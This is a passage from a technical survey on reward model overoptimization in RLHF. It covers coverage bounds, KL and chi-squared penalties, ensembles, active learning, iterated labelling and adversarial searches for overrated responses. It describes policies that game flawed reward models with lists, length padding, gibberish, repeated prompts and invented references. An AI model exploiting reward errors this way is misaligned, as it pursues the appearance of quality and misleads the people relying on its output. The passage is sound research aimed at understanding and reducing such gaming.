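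The paper derives the square root of the logarithm from a model in which every response has its own independent, normally distributed reward, so labels on one response give no information about any other, as in the table of separate scores. A policy can gain only by choosing responses that appear in the data, and M comparisons contain at most 2M of those. The best of 2M normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ · √(2 log(2M)), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The KL divergence K also limits the gain, to at most σ · √(2K). Optimisation beyond K ≈ log M therefore can't be expected to bring further gain, and doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 20,000 to 400 million.

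None of the test prompts appeared in training, so a literal table would have gained nothing on them, and the reward models must have generalised from other prompts. The good fit therefore doesn't show that real reward models work like tables. Still, the models' gains grew only about as fast as the theory allows for responses that share no information.

The reward model is more naturally compared to a very flexible curve. It generalizes a good deal from the responses annotators have judged, and more labels keep improving it, but the number of labels needed rises steeply with distance from those responses. How far this improvement continues is unknown. In this experiment, the same language model wrote all the training and test responses, and selection stopped at a divergence of about 8. Gao and colleagues trained policies while varying the number of labels, but they found no clean law for its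 effect.

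## Whether pessimism protects against the error

Pessimism lowers the estimated value of responses that the preference data cover poorly. This is meant to keep the policy away from the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. Developers can apply pessimism in two ways, which need different assumptions.

One way to apply pessimism is to form a confidence set of all reward functions in the model class that fit the labels well enough, then value each policy by the least favourable function in the set. The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues does this for linear rewards, and the algorithm of Liu and colleagues does something similar for general ones. Both guarantees assume that the true reward is in the model class. If it isn't, even the least favourable function may greatly overestimate a policy's value.

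The other way to be pessimistic is to leave the reward model's scores unchanged and penalize the policy for its distance from the labelled responses. The penalty depends only on how often the reference policy writes what the new policy writes, so it is the same for any model class and any cause of error. The KL penalty is one example, but its size doesn't match the error it has to prevent.

### How error grows with distance

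Suppose the reference policy wrote the labelled responses. For a given prompt, let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, and let ρ(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y) be the factor by which the new policy writes it more often. An average under π is the same as an average under π_ref in which each response has the weight ρ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average of |e| under π = average of ρ · |e| under π_ref ≤ √(average of ρ² under π_ref) · √(average of e² under π_ref)

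The average of ρ² under the reference policy equals the average of ρ under the new one. Call it C. It is another coverage coefficient. Writing ε for the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, the bound is

average error under the new policy ≤ √C · ε

If ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the average error under the new policy is at most 1.0.

The reference policy has a coefficient C of 1. For best-of-n sampling, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, if no two responses have the same score. Choosing the best of 16 can therefore raise an error from 0.1 to at most 0.29, and choosing the best of 1,000 can raise it to at most 2.2. If a policy writes only one kind of response, and that kind makes up a share p of the reference policy's output, C is 1/p.

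The derivation does not depend on why the reward model is wrong. In one version of the answer-length example, one label in 1,000 is for a 400-word answer, and a straight line fitted to unlimited labels overrates those answers by 2.65 points. A policy that writes only 400-word answers has C = 1,000. The line's root-mean-square error over the whole source is 0.092, so the bound allows an error of up to 2.9 points. The bound is nearly tight because most of the line's squared error falls on the rare long answers, which are the only ones this policy writes. If the reference policy never writes such answers, C is infinite for any policy that does. The bound then gives no information, but a policy penalized for C will never write them either.

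It matters whether e measures error against held-out labels or against what the developers want. If hurried annotators favour confident answers over correct ones, a reward model may predict their choices almost perfectly. Its error against held-out labels will then be small, while its error against what the developers want is already large on ordinary responses. A distance penalty limits how much this second error can grow but doesn't help detect it.

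### Why the KL penalty may be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether overoptimization happens because the labels hold too little information or because training uses them poorly. They lean towards the second answer and mainly criticize the KL penalty.

KL divergence is the average of log ρ under the new policy, whereas C is the average of ρ itself. In the earlier example of a policy that writes only one rare kind of response, the divergence is log(1/p) and C is 1/p. If that policy moves from a divergence of 10 to one of 20, the penalty doubles, but √C, which limits the error, grows by a factor of 148. For any fixed weight on KL divergence, the possible error eventually outgrows the penalty, until it reaches the full range of the scores.

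A penalty of β · C doesn't have this problem. The most by which the reward model can overrate a policy, after subtracting the penalty, is

ε · √C − β · C ≤ ε² / (4β)

and the right-hand side doesn't contain C. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the overrating can't exceed 0.25 points however far the policy moves. The cost is that the penalty also undervalues good policies, by β times their own coefficient, so a smaller β reduces one error and increases the other.

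Apart from constants, C is the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of distance between distributions. Huang and colleagues use it in chi-squared preference optimization. DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, treats β · log ρ as the policy's implicit reward for a response. The new method uses β · (ρ + log ρ) instead, which changes one line of code. They prove that the resulting policy maximises its implicit reward minus both a chi-squared and a KL penalty. If rewards span one point and β is 0.1, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about 11, up to a constant factor.

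Their theorem guarantees that the policy falls short of any other policy by at most order √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. For DPO, the comparable guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. They also prove that the imitation term Liu and colleagues add to DPO isn't enough for a guarantee of their kind, unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet. The best β depends on the unknown C, and they don't know how to choose β from data.

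The theorem assumes realizability, which here means that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. This assumption makes ε shrink as labels accumulate, but bounding the new policy's error in terms of ε doesn't require it. If the class is wrong, ε levels off above zero, and a chi-squared penalty on an ordinary reward model still limits the overrating to ε²/(4β), with ε at that level.

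One of their examples has one prompt and four responses. The reference policy writes a safe response, worth half a point, half the time, and almost all the rest of its output is a response worth nothing. The other two responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one is worth a point and the other nothing. When n is large, about one in seven datasets of n comparisons includes neither of these rare responses, and training may then give the full point to the worthless one. If n is 10,000 and β is below 0.054, the KL-penalised policy then writes the rare worthless response at least as often as the safe one and loses about a quarter of a point or more. With the chi-squared term added and β = 0.01, the policy writes that response only about 0.24% of the time. A KL penalty with β near 0.11 would also avoid the loss here, but it would restrict the policy too much in problems where rewards differ less.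 They need a more elaborate construction to give a problem in which no strength of the KL penalty works.

The difference also appears in the answer-length example with the rare long answers, even though the straight line is the wrong model class. The reference policy's true reward is 0.42. With the best possible β, the KL penalty raises it only to 0.46, while the chi-squared penalty raises it to 0.65. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the overrated 400-word answers rare also barely changes the policy among the short answers, where the scores are right and the policy could safely improve.

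### Lower bounds on answer length

The first kind of pessimism does best when the model class is right. The table uses the main version of the example, with 10,000 labels on answers of up to 100 words and a policy that may write up to 400. It shows what happens if the policy maximises a 95% lower bound (the predicted score minus 1.96 standard errors) instead of the score, assuming that each fit equals its average.

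| Model class | Length with the highest score | Length with the highest lower bound | Lower bound there | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 400 words | 400 words | 2.80 | 0 |
| Quadratic curve | 200 words | about 125 words | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Score for each ten-word range | Depends on starting values | 100 words | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The best possible true reward is 1, at 200 words.

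Pessimism doesn't protect against the error when the fit is a straight line. A standard error measures how much the fit would vary from one set of labels to another, and a line with two coefficients varies little. More labels move the lower bound further from the true value. With a million labels, the bound at 400 words rises to 3.02, while the true value is still 0.

With the quadratic curve, pessimism loses 0.14 points on an average dataset, because the policy stops at 125 words when it could have gone to 200. But it prevents most of the errors caused by an unlucky dataset. The lower bound keeps rising to 400 words in only about one dataset in 800, compared with about 14% of datasets for the fitted curve.

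For the table of separate scores, the labels give no information about lengths above 100 words. The lower bound there is therefore the lowest reward considered possible, so the policy stays within the lengths that the labels cover.

A penalty on distance would keep the policy to 100 words or fewer in all three cases, since no labelled answer is longer. If the penalty is otherwise weak, the true reward approaches 0.75. That is much higher than the lower bound achieves with the straight line and slightly lower than it achieves with the curve, which developers can trust for a short way past the data. Someone who believes in the model class should therefore prefer the lower bound, but few developers of neural reward models have reason to be that confident.

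### Errors that every model shares

Neural networks don't come with standard errors, so developers who want to estimate a reward model's uncertainty usually train several models and measure the spread of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how well this works. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the versions differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks, again changing only the seed, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

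On held-out data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one point. Yet at every size and on both tasks, two models from different pretraining seeds ranked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since 16 responses from one policy can include several about equally good ones. But models from other pretraining seeds also scored the top-ranked responses much lower than the model that had ranked them first did, and this gap remained in the larger models. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, probably because they made some of the same mistakes. Reinforcement learning reduced the agreement further, mostly when the KL penalty was weak.

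Combining five reward models into an ensemble improved best-of-n sampling on summaries. The output chosen by a single large reward model beat the reference policy's output 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for ensembles that varied the pretraining seed. The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share the smaller models' errors. The ensembles also did better under a second judge, a prompted language model that hadn't seen the comparisons, but the policies trained by reinforcement learning showed more overoptimization under that judge.

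The plain mean of the five scores usually did as well as more conservative rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging out the members' separate mistakes, and less from pessimism.

The ensembles didn't stop several kinds of overoptimization. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses, so the labels showed no obvious preference for them. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the responses from policies trained against three of the five members, and from the policy trained against the ensemble. On the Reddit task, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the posts. On the third task, where the reward was factual consistency with a news article, policies wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All members rewarded this,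 and the ensemble brought only small gains.

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into regions where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

An ensemble is in effect a few reward functions from the identified set, the functions that fit the labels equally well, and the training procedure determines which ones. If two of them assign different gaps to the same pair of responses, at least one is wrong, but even if they all agree, they may all be wrong. Extrapolation error is therefore detectable only where plausible models disagree, and whether they disagree depends on what the developers vary. Five straight lines fitted to the same labels are identical whatever the seed, so their spread at 400 words is zero even though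 they are all wrong by 3 points. An ensemble of the line and the quadratic curve would reveal a problem there, because their scores differ by about 3 points, but the developers would have to think of trying a curve.

The same limitation affects confidence sets that treat the network's features as fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these sets account for the uncertainty from having finitely many comparisons but not the uncertainty in the pretrained representations.

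### Why an earlier experiment looked better

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a large reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of people. Each of their ensembles contained five much smaller models, all started from the same pretrained network. They tried two conservative rules for combining the five scores. One took the lowest score, and the other subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean.

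In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither conservative rule produced any overoptimization, even when 25% of the labels were deliberately flipped. The plain mean did overoptimize with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final reward.

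Some of the difference from the other experiment may come from the labels. Randomly flipping labels causes errors that tend to differ between separately trained models, and an ensemble handles such errors well. The true reward is also a neural network, so beyond the labelled pairs it may continue a pattern much as the smaller networks do, whereas people stop wanting longer summaries at some point. If so, the experiment contained few of the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found with human labels. Coste and colleagues show that pessimism can work when the error differs between models, but their design probably couldn't establish more than that.

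### What the choice of rule can change

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules for combining an ensemble are cases of one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts belief towards the lower scores and pays for each shift in KL divergence. The resulting score is

−β · log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members)

The formula gives roughly the mean score when β is very large and roughly the minimum when β is near zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it becomes the mean score minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance rule of Coste and colleagues.

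Suppose eight of ten members give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and the formula with β = 1 gives 0.43. With β = 0.25, the formula gives −0.6 and the variance rule gives about −1.5, which is lower than any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five members, the estimate's typical error is about 71%.

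If all ten members give the response 2 points, every rule returns 2. The choice of rule matters only when the members disagree, so Hahami and colleagues stress that the pessimistic score is only as informative as the distribution of rewards behind it. They also derive an optimistic counterpart, in which Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty, with no adversary, raises the score of an uncertain response above the mean. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make pessimism correct, and developers have to decide that they want protection against the worst case.

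A better estimate of uncertainty might still help. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: an ensemble of small output networks on a shared language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters (small sets of added weights) inside the language model, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian linear output layer. The Bayesian layer measures uncertainty as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the network's representation of a response and H summarizes the differences between the two responses in each compared pair. This is almost the coverage coefficient of Zhu and colleagues, which links the method directly to theory.

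No method was consistently best on RewardBench, a standard test with fixed pairs of responses. The Bayesian layer led in most settings but fell behind on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. All four methods had fairly accurate confidence bounds on the test pairs. But the comparison deliberately leaves out policy training, so it can't show whether the bounds would still be accurate on responses from an optimised policy.

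### Training the reward model against its own choices

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model in repeated steps, without relying on disagreement between separately trained models. At each step, a base policy writes several responses to a prompt and the current reward model scores them. Training then lowers the score of the top-scoring response relative to responses from a reference policy, while penalising any loss of fit to the human comparisons.

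Fine-tuning a reward model to lower its high scores leaves a response's score high only if lowering it would make the model fit the comparisons worse. Even if five models all happen to overrate lists, this fine-tuning can remove the excess when the comparisons contain little evidence about lists. It would also lower the scores of good responses of an unfamiliar kind, because the comparisons contain little evidence about those either.

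Summaries of Reddit posts chosen by best-of-n sampling with the fine-tuned reward model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original model. Xu and colleagues also trained policies against the pessimistic model with no KL penalty. These policies moved far from the data but still performed at least about as well as policies trained with existing methods, including DPO and chi-squared preference optimization. This suggests that the KL penalty can be too strong for some policies and too weak for others.

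Their method is still pessimism of the first kind, a search for the least favourable reward function that fits the data. Their guarantee applies when the data cover the comparison policy, under assumptions similar to those of Liu and colleagues. If the reward model in the answer-length example were a straight line, fine-tuning could change little, because lowering the score at 400 words would tilt the whole line and worsen its fit to the short answers. A large network can usually lower one region without disturbing another. That flexibility helps here, although it also let the network extrapolate badly.

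### When the class contains the truth and pessimism still fails

Although a wrong model class has been the main danger so far, the first kind of pessimism can also fail when the model class is right. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) give an example in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. In their simplified problem, each response is either good (1) or bad (0), annotators label several responses to each training prompt without error, and the aim is to pick a good response from the reference policy's output on a new prompt.

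In their example, every prompt has the same two possible responses, A and B. For every prompt except one, A is good and B may be good or bad. For the exceptional prompt, B is good and A may be good or bad. The model class contains every reward function of this form, including the true one.

If the labels haven't yet revealed the exceptional prompt, some of the functions that fit them make A good and B bad on a new prompt. For others, the new prompt is the exceptional one, so B is good and A is bad. A pessimist who gives each response the lowest reward that any of these functions gives it will give both 0 and have no basis for choosing.

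Yet the problem is easy, because choosing A on every new prompt can be wrong on only one prompt. That prompt will soon appear among the labels unless it is rare, in which case the mistake has little effect on average. Hanneke and colleagues prove more generally which classes a learner can handle in this setting, using a method that learns to compare pairs of responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

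They also give an example where pessimism helps. The possible responses have a fixed order, and those up to some unknown cutoff are good. A learner who first fits a good-or-bad reward function and then optimises it can't reliably choose between two responses next to the cutoff. A pessimistic learner chooses the earlier one, which must be good if either is.

The failure comes from applying the worst case to each response separately. The lowest reward for A and the lowest reward for B come from two different reward functions, and at most one of them can be true. The estimator of Zhu and colleagues instead takes the worst case for a whole policy. Under any single function, a policy that writes A on every new prompt is wrong on at most one of them, while a policy that always writes B could be wrong on all but one. The worst-case value of always writing A is therefore high as long as no single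 new prompt is very common, and whole-policy pessimism would choose A. The ensemble rules that developers use in practice, including the minimum and the variance penalty, penalize each response separately.

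## Whether labelling new kinds of response removes the error

Unlike pessimism, new labels can correct the reward model's scores. In the length example, labels on longer answers removed most of the error, though they would have helped less if the model class had contained only straight lines. But developers rarely know in advance which kinds of response need labels. They can label the current policy's responses and repeat this after each round of training, label the comparisons where the reward model's predictions are most uncertain, or search for responses whose scores are too high.

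### Coverage is relative to a policy

Because coverage depends on the policy, it changes with each round of training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define it for comparisons in which one policy π writes both responses. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the responses' features, averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient for a target policy π′ is the smallest C for which

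V(π′) ≤ C · V(π)

This means that the variance of any weighted sum of the features under π′ is at most C times its variance under π.

Suppose the only feature is whether a response contains a list. If the reference policy writes a list 1% of the time and the target policy half the time, the feature's variances are 0.0099 and 0.25, so C is about 25. Only 2% of the reference policy's comparisons pair a response that has a list with one that doesn't. If a round of training raises the frequency of lists to 20%, that share rises to 32% and C falls to 1.6. But if training goes too far and the policy puts a list in every response, its comparisons contain no information about lists, and C is infinite.

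Kim and colleagues give conditions under which coverage improves from round to round. They study repeated DPO, in which annotators label pairs from the latest policy and training then updates it. The target is the best policy under the true reward and a KL penalty. If each batch is large enough, every update moves the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better, which makes the next batch more informative. Reaching an error of ε then takes on the order of C · log(1/ε) labels, where C is the worst coverage coefficient within a fixed distance of the target. Methods that use only comparisons from the starting policy need on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 5C labels with rounds and 10,000C without them. The proof assumes realizability and that annotators' choices exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model under the true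 reward.

### Labelling the current policy's responses

Whether the rounds converge can depend on whether developers keep the earlier labels. In the original length example, the labels cover answers of 50 to 200 words, and the first policy writes answers of 2,000 words. Suppose each policy's answers vary slightly in length, so that new comparisons show whether people want longer or shorter answers near its usual length. Suppose also that the reward model's slope changes linearly between neighbouring labelled lengths and stays constant beyond the last one. The table shows the policies that result if developers keep all the labels or only the newest, with a minimum length of 50 words.

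| Policy | Length, all labels | True reward | Length, newest labels only | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | −14 | 2,000 | −14 |
| 2 | 1,100 | −5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 650 | −0.5 | 2,000 | −14 |
| 4 | 425 | 1.75 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 312 | 2.9 | 2,000 | −14 |

If the reward model is trained on all the labels, its reward peaks halfway between the longest answer that people found too short and the shortest they found too long, so each round halves the range between them. If it is trained on only the newest labels, it learns from the 2,000-word answers that shorter is better and extends this to every length. Labels on the 50-word answers then train it to prefer longer answers, and the policies alternate forever.

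Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds with language models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the annotators and defined the true reward. In each round, the latest policy, which had 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs, a proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels, and a policy was trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most configurations had eight runs with different random seeds.

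The true score of the first-round policy fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at high divergence, however the experimenters combined the labels. Keeping all the labels worked best, but even a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 did much better than the first one, which was trained on 1,000 labels from the starting policy. This is good evidence that coverage matters, since the number of labels was the same and only their source had changed. It is less clear how much of the further gain from keeping all the labels comes from their variety, because by the fourth round there were four times as many, and no run used 4,000 labels from the starting policy.

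Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of learned and true scores moved closer and then apart as the policy's divergence grew. So later policies still left the region that the labels covered, although they lost less by doing so. The remaining error could also come from the proxies' small size, since even the larger one had about a fortieth as many parameters as the model that supplied the labels.

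The results were much worse when each round continued training the previous policy. Policies that overoptimized early were hard to recover, and the average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training. That loss may also make the next labels less useful, as with the policy that puts a list in every response.

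An appendix to the same paper gives a theoretical reason why repeated rounds of labelling may not converge. A reward model is performatively stable if developers can train a policy against it, refit it to labels on that policy's responses, and get the same reward model back. Repeated refitting approaches a stable model at a steady rate if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition, because a slight change in the scores can change which response scores highest.

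Even a stable reward model may be wrong about responses that its policy never writes. Labelling the policy's own responses exposes overrated responses, because the policy learns to write them, but not underrated ones. If a reward model wrongly gives worked examples a low score, the policy stops writing them and annotators get no chance to correct the score.

If the model class is wrong, keeping all the labels is also harder to defend, because older labels can worsen the fit to the newest responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to covariate shift when the model is misspecified.

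Developers can also make the rounds much shorter. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a reward model and a policy with 9 billion parameters after every 64 choices, and selected pairs of responses using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. A larger reward model again made the choices instead of people. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their policy matched one trained in a single round on 200,000. They also project that a million choices would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The two methods differ in more than how recent their labels are, so the tenfold reduction in choices doesn't measure the benefit of better coverage.

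Earlier online methods did well for a number of batches and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal for the policy. This changed neither the labels nor how the reward model learned from them, so fresh labels alone evidently hadn't been enough to keep training stable.

Some methods update the reward model during policy training without collecting new human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift toward updating the reward model and policy together, and its own method is self-supervised. Such an update may select a better reward function among those that fit the human labels, but it adds no evidence about what people want.

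### Choosing the most informative comparisons

Active learning can direct labels to responses that the policy has stopped writing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose each comparison together with the annotator who will judge it. They assume a reward that is linear in fixed features and give each annotator a rationality β, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A less rational annotator makes noisier choices. Let z be the feature difference between two responses, p the predicted probability that the annotator prefers one of them, and H the matrix that sums up the information from earlier comparisons. The method picks the comparison and annotator with the highest value of

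p(1 − p) · β² · zᵀH⁻¹z

This choice increases the determinant of H the most, which shrinks the volume of the confidence region for the weights. Statisticians call it a D-optimal design.

The factor zᵀH⁻¹z is large when earlier comparisons provide little information about the direction z, and it is close to the square of Zhu and colleagues' coverage coefficient. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for near-ties. It is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win and about 0.05 when one of them wins 95% of the time. The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is also based on the idea that near-ties are the most informative comparisons to label.

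A more rational annotator can be less informative. For a one-point gap, p(1 − p) · β² is 0.20 when β is 1 but 0.17 when β is 5, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

This rule would fix the four-response problem in which annotators compare a₁ with a₂ 9,999 times and a₂ with a₃ once. Another comparison of a₂ with a₃ would double the determinant computed over the two features that differ, while another comparison of a₁ with a₂ would raise it by about 0.01%. The method would therefore soon collect the labels that show a₁ is bad.

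In a simulation with 10,000 candidate comparisons and a budget of 1,000 labels, the average error in the weights was 1.25 with the method and 3.30 with random selection. Liu and colleagues also selected 5,000 labels from about 34,000 comparisons in PRISM. They used the resulting reward models to choose among the dataset's two to four responses to each prompt. The chosen responses had an average human rating of 69.7, compared with 68.7 for random selection. The gain is statistically significant but small, and choosing among so few existing responses hardly tests how a reward model performs far from its data.

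The method can select only from comparisons that someone has put in the pool. Another simulation in the paper illustrates what happens if the pool lacks the response that matters. It has four possible responses, with these features and true rewards:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (0.2, 0, 0.1) | −0.10 |
| a₂ | (0.1, −0.9, 0.1) | −0.09 |
| a₃ | (0.2, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.29 |
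| a₄ | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.01 |

The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 1). According to the supplement, the data consist of random draws of a₁, a₂ and a₃ and deliberately exclude a₄, the best response. Over 100 runs, the error in the estimated weights fell as the data grew, but the loss of the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, stayed flat. The selection rule did not cause the flat loss, because it was not used to collect these data.

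If every comparison is between two of the first three responses, there are only two independent feature differences. The reward has three weights, so one combination of them stays undetermined however many labels there are. The loss stays flat because the score of a₄ relative to the others depends on that combination. For example, of all the weight vectors that fit unlimited comparisons perfectly, the shortest gives a₂ a score of 0.114 and a₄ a score of −0.002, so the greedy policy picks a₂ and loses 0.10. More labels can still improve the estimate in the other two directions.

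In this case, labelling a new kind of response would remove the error. Comparisons that include a₄ would measure the missing direction, which no number of the old labels can do. If the pool contained such a comparison, the selection rule would pick it immediately, because zᵀH⁻¹z grows without limit in a direction with no data.

### Searching for overrated responses

An adversarial search can produce the missing responses itself. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model to write responses on which two reward models disagree. Its reward is

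r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

where r₁ is the score from the model under attack, r₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. This applies only if r₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the adversary receives a much lower reward. The search therefore favours responses that look good to the first model and very bad to the other.

The method exposed mistakes in three reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Human judges examined about 50 attacks on each model and found the attack response worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

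Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the adversarial responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. In a synthetic test, however, the highest true reward a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was protection against later decline. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another.

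A failed attack is weak evidence that no overrated responses remain. This search relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses errors they share, like the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found across an ensemble. A stronger search may also find overrated responses that a weaker one missed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, an adversarially trained model looked fairly robust in the standard test but lost much of its protection when the attacker searched more deeply and tried more variants.

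No annotator judged the 1,000 new training examples. The training procedure labels every adversarial response "rejected", on the assumption that a response is probably bad if the reward models disagree about it so much. The synthetic test supports this for extreme cases: the correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 among adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. The automatic label is still a form of pessimism, and it will be wrong when a good response is unfamiliar enough to make the reward models disagree.

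### Two definitions of the true reward

The labels in the experiments on rounds were correct by construction, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. When people do the labelling, it can remove extrapolation error only if they give the right answer about the new responses. The right answer depends on how one defines the true reward where there are no labels yet.

The true reward can be defined as whatever would explain annotators' choices if they compared the new responses. Their labels are then right apart from random noise, and with a suitable model class, labelling enough of the new responses removes the error. But this definition is incomplete unless it specifies who the annotators are, how much time they have and what they can check. The true reward can also be defined as what the designers want. In that case annotators can be systematically wrong, and collecting more of their labels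 won't correct those errors.

The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues give some direct evidence that the choice of judge matters. For the reward model on which human judges confirmed 83% of attacks, the language model DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human sample was smaller and the language models' verdicts counted only if they stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. Still, with Llama 405B as the annotator, developers would probably have left many of these mistakes uncorrected, and many wouldn't count as mistakes under the first definition.

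A more sceptical view is that a reward function may have no correct extension beyond its training distribution. A score for a response outside that distribution can be wrong only if the true reward already has a value for that response. But annotators may form a preference only when someone asks them, and the designers may never have thought about such a response. In that case the label records a new decision, and there was no earlier fact for the reward model to get wrong. This is plausible for responses that raise new questions of taste or value, but much less so for padding, which people would reject as soon as they read it.

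Invented references are another case where the designers' wishes are clear. Suppose no labelled answer contains references, and the policy starts to add invented ones. The designers would take 3 points off for this, but the reward model happens to add 1. The labels are consistent with any value, including the right one, so the whole error of 4 points comes from non-identification. The developers then collect 5,000 comparisons between answers with and without invented references. The annotators, who have two minutes for each comparison and can't look anything up, choose the answer with references 73% of the time, which implies a bonus of 1 point.

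The score and the error haven't changed, but the labels now determine the score, so the error has become objective misspecification. If the reward model had happened to take 1 point off before the labelling, the new labels would have doubled its error from 2 points to 4.

Labelling has also made the error harder to detect. Before the labelling, an ensemble might have disagreed about references, and a lower bound on the reward would have discouraged the policy from producing them. With 5,000 comparisons, the standard error of the bonus is only about 0.03 points, so the ensemble would agree on the bonus and the lower bound would barely reduce it. Further rounds with the same annotators would confirm the bonus, since the policy would keep producing references that look convincing. The developers would need annotators with enough time and access to look the references up.
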